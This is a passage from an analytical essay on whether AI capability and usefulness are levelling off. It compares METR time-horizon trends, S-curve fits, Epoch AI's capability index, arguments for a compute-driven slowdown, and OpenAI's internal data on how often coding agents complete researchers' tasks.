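Later models allow a better test of the S-curve, which would level off at twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed midpoint, had a horizon of a little over two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling below about five hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026, four days before the date on the preprint. That spring, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours. It had enlarged its task set after measuring GPT-5, so the comparison is inexact, but a five-hour ceiling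 looks untenable.

#### Base models and reasoning as separate curves

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model that is harder to dismiss. In it, an AI system's time horizon is the product of its base capability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They argue that base capability had been levelling off because further scaling was too expensive, and that reasoning then sustained overall growth. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

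They support this with a theorem about the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, all the components grow exponentially and their growth rates add up. Each time a component passes its midpoint, its growth rate drops out of the sum. With three components, the combined growth rate falls from 3 to roughly 2, then 1, then 0. The product looks close to exponential for a long time and flattens after the last midpoint, unless somebody invents a new component.

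The theorem alone would not predict the acceleration of 2024, because under it the combined rate can only fall. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can produce an acceleration, because the boost applies only to models trained to reason.

This model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so nothing released before that date could decide between the two. METR's chart was little help because, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes, it ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's November update, which used longer tasks, reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

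The second model also implies a ceiling on the time horizon. At its midpoint, the reasoning component has reached half its final height, so it can at most double the horizon after June 2026. Extending METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, from GPT-5's two hours gives a horizon of six to seven hours in July 2026. If base capability had roughly levelled off by then, the horizon would stop at about 13 hours, but the lower bound for Mythos Preview was already higher.

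The ECI is also hard to reconcile with a slowdown since the summer. The relation Ho and colleagues found between the index and METR's results implies roughly four ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. If that relation still holds, the nine- or ten-point rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 corresponds to more than two doublings in five months, whereas the second model allowed about one more doubling in total.

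None of this rules out S-curves in general, because anyone can refit one with a higher ceiling whenever new models exceed the old ceiling, and no data from a growing series can exclude the refitted curve. Ge and colleagues claimed no more than that an S-curve remains possible. They called continued exponential growth plausible, said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, and asked others to check the rival curves against later data. So far, the exponential has predicted those data better, and where it was wrong, its predictions were too low.

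### The records of autumn 2026

By 23 October 2026, three companies were within three points of each other at the top of the index. Mantell and Stewart list GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Google DeepMind, which had released Argon to the public ten days earlier, had not been so close to the frontier since February. Its previous model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 157 in early September.

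Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on its release on 9 November. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted in September gives 167.9 for that date, and the 90% prediction interval for a new record ends at 173.9. The score is six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, and at the upper end of the prediction interval. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but add that it is "just one data point".

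Fable 5.2's true excess over the trend is probably smaller, because the trend line and the score come from different editions of the index. Astra's score rose two points between September and October, before Epoch AI announced its Bayesian method, so new test results are a more likely cause than the method. If all scores at the top of the scale rose by two points, Fable 5.2 is about four points above the trend and well within the interval. The new method adds uncertainty because scores near the top may depend on how it treats perfect results, as Tim H objected.

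A single score above the trend could be an outlier, a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. GPT-4 was also above its trend, and the record then hardly moved for a year while other models caught up. If Fable 5.2 is a similar outlier, the next few records should fall back towards the trend line. If they don't, it will take several more records, all scored in the same edition of the index, to tell a one-off jump from a faster rate.

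Newer models have already come out, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, thezvi calls it the latest frontier model and considers it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. A second model from a different company with a score near 174 would make it less likely that Fable 5.2's result is a fluke, but it would not show that the rate of progress had risen.

### The case for a slowdown ahead

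The more serious arguments for a slowdown concern the resources that progress requires. The technologist and author Ramez Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with other technologies, but he sees no runaway acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that progress gets harder as ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Just maintaining the present rate may then require better AI. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

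In the simplest model of such a loop, people and chips bring one unit of progress, which makes AI good enough to add a further r units. Those add r² units, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − r). At r = 1, the loop sustains itself. If it is five to ten times too weak to do so, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway. A loop this weak rules out an explosion but doesn't imply a plateau, because the pace of progress then depends mainly on people and chips.

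The supply of chips is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The philosopher Toby Ord expects limits on scaling compute to slow progress.

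The effect of a compute slowdown depends on how capability responds to compute. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of ECI points, the index rises at a constant rate when compute grows 2.5-fold a year. If compute is also the only source of the current 14 points a year, and its growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the index would rise by about 6 points a year. That is the pace of the non-reasoning models, and it would be a marked slowdown but far from a plateau.

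The main objection is that progress has not come from compute alone. The index began rising faster in 2024, while growth in new computing capacity was slowing, and the most likely cause is a new way of training. Worldwide capacity is only a rough guide to how much compute a leading developer uses for training, but METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. However, nobody can predict when the next invention on the scale of reasoning will come. Forecasting a continued rise of 14 points a year means assuming that such inventions will keep coming, or that developers can still gain a lot from the present ones.

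METR's rough figures from its work at Anthropic imply that progress there was twice as fast as before with AI's help and would have been 1.2 times as fast without it. In the simple model, that puts r, the strength of the loop, at about 0.4, which is two to four times Naam's range but still well short of 1. If METR is right, AI is already more than offsetting the growing difficulty of research, at least at one company and on tasks that a computer can score.

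Naam published his essay on 27 September 2026, before METR's assessment and Fable 5.2. The public record up to that summer supported his view. Progress was 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5, even though developers were using more and more AI in their research. He also noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

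## Benchmark scores and usefulness at work

Every trend in the previous section comes from tests. The record score could keep rising by 15 points a year without models getting any better at people's jobs, and some critics suspect that their usefulness has levelled off.

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. Reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task. Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply where success is ill defined or slow to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Developers can therefore improve models most on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. If most jobs depend on other kinds of task, scores could rise for years with little benefit to people's work.

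The way designers choose tasks adds to the problem. In a note on the limits of its time horizon, METR (2026) says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Tasks that models won't be able to do for another decade are unlikely to be included, so progress on such a test will look faster than progress on a random sample of human work.

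In the same note, time horizons are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, says that it is unclear how the rapid rise in capability corresponds to real-world impact, and that models could not yet reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant.

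### Naam's comparison with company data

In November 2026 Naam tried to measure the gap between tests and work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses three sets of data on tasks that employees of AI companies gave to AI agents:

- OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, gives success rates by task length for each month from January to July.
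- Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period.
- OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the series to October.

Naam uses these figures to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data would give because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

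He then uses METR's chart to estimate time horizons for the same models. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five-point increase in ECI score, so a model's score gives a rough estimate of its horizon. The estimates are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the real figures. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario that predicts very fast progress, overestimates the length of real tasks by more than 100 times.

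The predictions for METR's chart are extrapolations, since the longest 80% horizon on it is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes, and Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's staff were using in October.

Part of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is used to measure task length. Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the programmers whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a 16-minute task there could be up to 160 minutes long by METR's measure, which would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3. Naam replies that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the gaps he finds are well over tenfold.

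METR's horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated them without assuming that METR knows exactly how long each task takes people. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

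### Low but rising success rates

A 33-fold gap does not imply a plateau. It is about five doublings, so if the time horizon doubles every four months both on tests and at work, the horizon at work is about 20 months behind but growing just as fast. Naam similarly notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. He also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend.

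OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures in the first two rows of the table. The other rows are estimates from a logistic curve through each month's two success rates. Each group of tasks is plotted at the midpoint of its time range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

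| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon became 2.6 times as long in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is only a little slower than the four-month doubling on METR's tests. The 80% horizon barely changed. The same data can thus show either Naam's slow growth or a fairly normal pace of progress, depending on the success rate one chooses.

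The 80% estimates are the less reliable of the two, because they extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. The October estimate matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since it leaves out his adjustment. He also had data on shorter tasks.

The 80% horizon also needs careful interpretation because a few impossible requests can shorten it a great deal. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours on feasible requests, whose odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, has an 80% horizon of one hour on those requests. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, the agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which limits it to tasks of up to half an hour. With 15% impossible requests, the 80% horizon falls to a quarter of an hour, while the 50% horizon falls much less, to about 2.8 hours. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect,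 and he says the remaining uncertainty does not alter his conclusions much.

His figures still matter to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. An agent that fails half the time can save effort if mistakes are easy to spot, but not if finding them takes as long as doing the task. Where mistakes are that hard to find, usefulness may have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon suggests.

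### How OpenAI judged its agents

According to its September report, OpenAI based the earlier estimates on a random 2% of its researchers' conversations with coding agents. An AI system estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, as well as any point on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI has since updated the method, but the March and October figures in the table come from the same report.

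These rates reflect real work better than benchmark scores do, because employees gave the agents tasks they wanted done. The rates may still be wrong in several ways.

The most serious problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. The mix matters because success rates vary widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 29% when building environments for training and testing models and 25% when writing code to run models for users.

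Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and the last kind of coding, and the success rate for each stayed the same. If monitoring rose from 20% to 50% of the tasks, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI saw especially large increases in technical help and monitoring between January and August, so this kind of shift may explain some of the reported rise. But to explain all 23 points of the rise on tasks of two to four hours, monitoring's share would have to grow by 43 percentage points. Researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which probably lowered success rates.

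Leaving out uncertain outcomes brings back some of the bias of benchmarks. If agents do worse on tasks whose results are hard to judge, the published rates are too high. The classifier may also miss errors. TechRadar reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If the classifier overestimates how long people need, it may put an easy one-hour task in the two-to-four-hour group. A constant error of this sort would affect the level more than the trend.

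Finally, researchers were using far more computing power. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Most of the increase may have gone into additional tasks. But if researchers also put more agents on the same task, part of the higher success rate reflects more computing power rather than better models.

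None of these problems makes a plateau likely. Success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and rose even faster on the longer ones, so the biases would have to be very large, and all in one direction, to produce these gains without any real progress. But the biases are large enough to make the exact growth rate doubtful.

### Tasks that require judgement

Research coding is still a favourable case for AI, because a program usually either runs or doesn't. METR's November 2026 update also covered tasks with no answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither is an everyday office task, but both require telling good work from bad when no computer can check it, and research depends on that ability.

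The models nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR described models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". The bar was presumably lower than usefulness to METR. Despite this improvement, a chart of the number of useful designs would have stayed at zero all year and looked like a plateau, much as early FrontierMath scores did.

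The size of the improvement is unclear because the grades are verbal, with no unit for the difference between them, and depend on the opinions of a few people at one organisation. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

Mantell and Stewart describe a test closer to a job, in which Epoch AI researchers Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks from the institute's own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

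No model could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first. The leading closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

This matches the pattern in METR's results and supports the view that benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness at work. Epoch AI tested only current models, so the result is not evidence of a plateau. A model from 2024 might have failed all 11 tasks completely or come as close as Astra did. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are also too few to measure small differences between models.

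Epoch AI's test probably understates how useful the models are to someone who supervises them. OpenAI found that in its data up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a correction halfway through would fail the test but might still save its user most of a day.

### Why more code need not mean more software

A different approach is to ignore the tasks and count what people produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Much of the extra code may have had little value, or writing code may never have been the slowest part of the job.

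A simple model illustrates the second explanation. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the time needed to release software, that planning, testing, review and decisions take the other 64%, and that AI speeds up only the coding.

| Speed of coding | Time per release | Additional releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 100% | – |
| 2 × | 82% | 22% |
| 2.8 × | 77% | 30% |
| 4 × | 73% | 37% |
| 8 × | 69% | 46% |
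| 16 × | 66% | 51% |
| No time at all | 64% | 56% |

The 36% share was chosen to match the figures of Demirer and colleagues, where a 180% increase means 2.8 times as much coding. Beyond that, each doubling of coding speed raises releases by less than the one before, and even instant coding could raise them by no more than 56% in total. Anyone who looked only at releases would report a plateau, even though the AI's coding speed doubled at every step.

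In this sense, usefulness can level off while capability grows, but only as long as AI cannot help with the rest of the job. If AI also took over half of the remaining work, the maximum would rise from 1.56 to more than three times the original number of releases. Usefulness could therefore stay nearly flat for years and then rise quickly, even if models kept improving at the same pace.

OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research. Its September report says the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and that computing power is a further limit. Some older bottlenecks have already eased. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

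So far, though, the extra activity has not sped up progress by a comparable amount. ixbt.com reports that the work agents do each day at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 working days per researcher. Yet on OpenAI's version of the ECI, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the whole frontier since late 2024. The two rates cover different periods and models, but the difference between them is far smaller than the elevenfold increase in agents' work.

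Part of the reason may be that people still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's specialists said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mainly from humans, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent. Even so, in a survey of 101 people in the research organisation, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power, for three months to keep access to the best agents. These answers are hypothetical and come from people who build the product, but they suggest that recent models have improved at more than benchmarks.

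### What evidence from work could reveal

An index can show that models are still improving on tests, but not whether the improvement helps anyone at work. Each of the other kinds of evidence could show this if researchers repeated the same measurement over several generations of models.

| Evidence | Result that would suggest a plateau at work | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on employees' own tasks | New models do no better than old ones on the same mix of tasks | Unclear requests or faulty tools limit the success rate |
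| Tasks scored by experts | Experts who don't know which model did the work rate new models no higher | The experts disagree, or the bar is too high to show small gains |
| Trial tasks from a real job | New models keep failing the same tasks for the same reasons | The models lack information or access that an employee would have |
| Counts of finished work | Output stops rising although people use newer models | Another part of the job has become the bottleneck |

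Success rates on employees' tasks would be the most useful of these for detecting a plateau early, because they can change within months and don't depend on how a whole company organises its work. OpenAI could keep a fixed sample of its researchers' requests from early 2026 and run each new model on it, so that changes in what employees delegate don't affect the results. Output counts take longer to change, but only they would show whether the extra code and experiments lead to something people can use.
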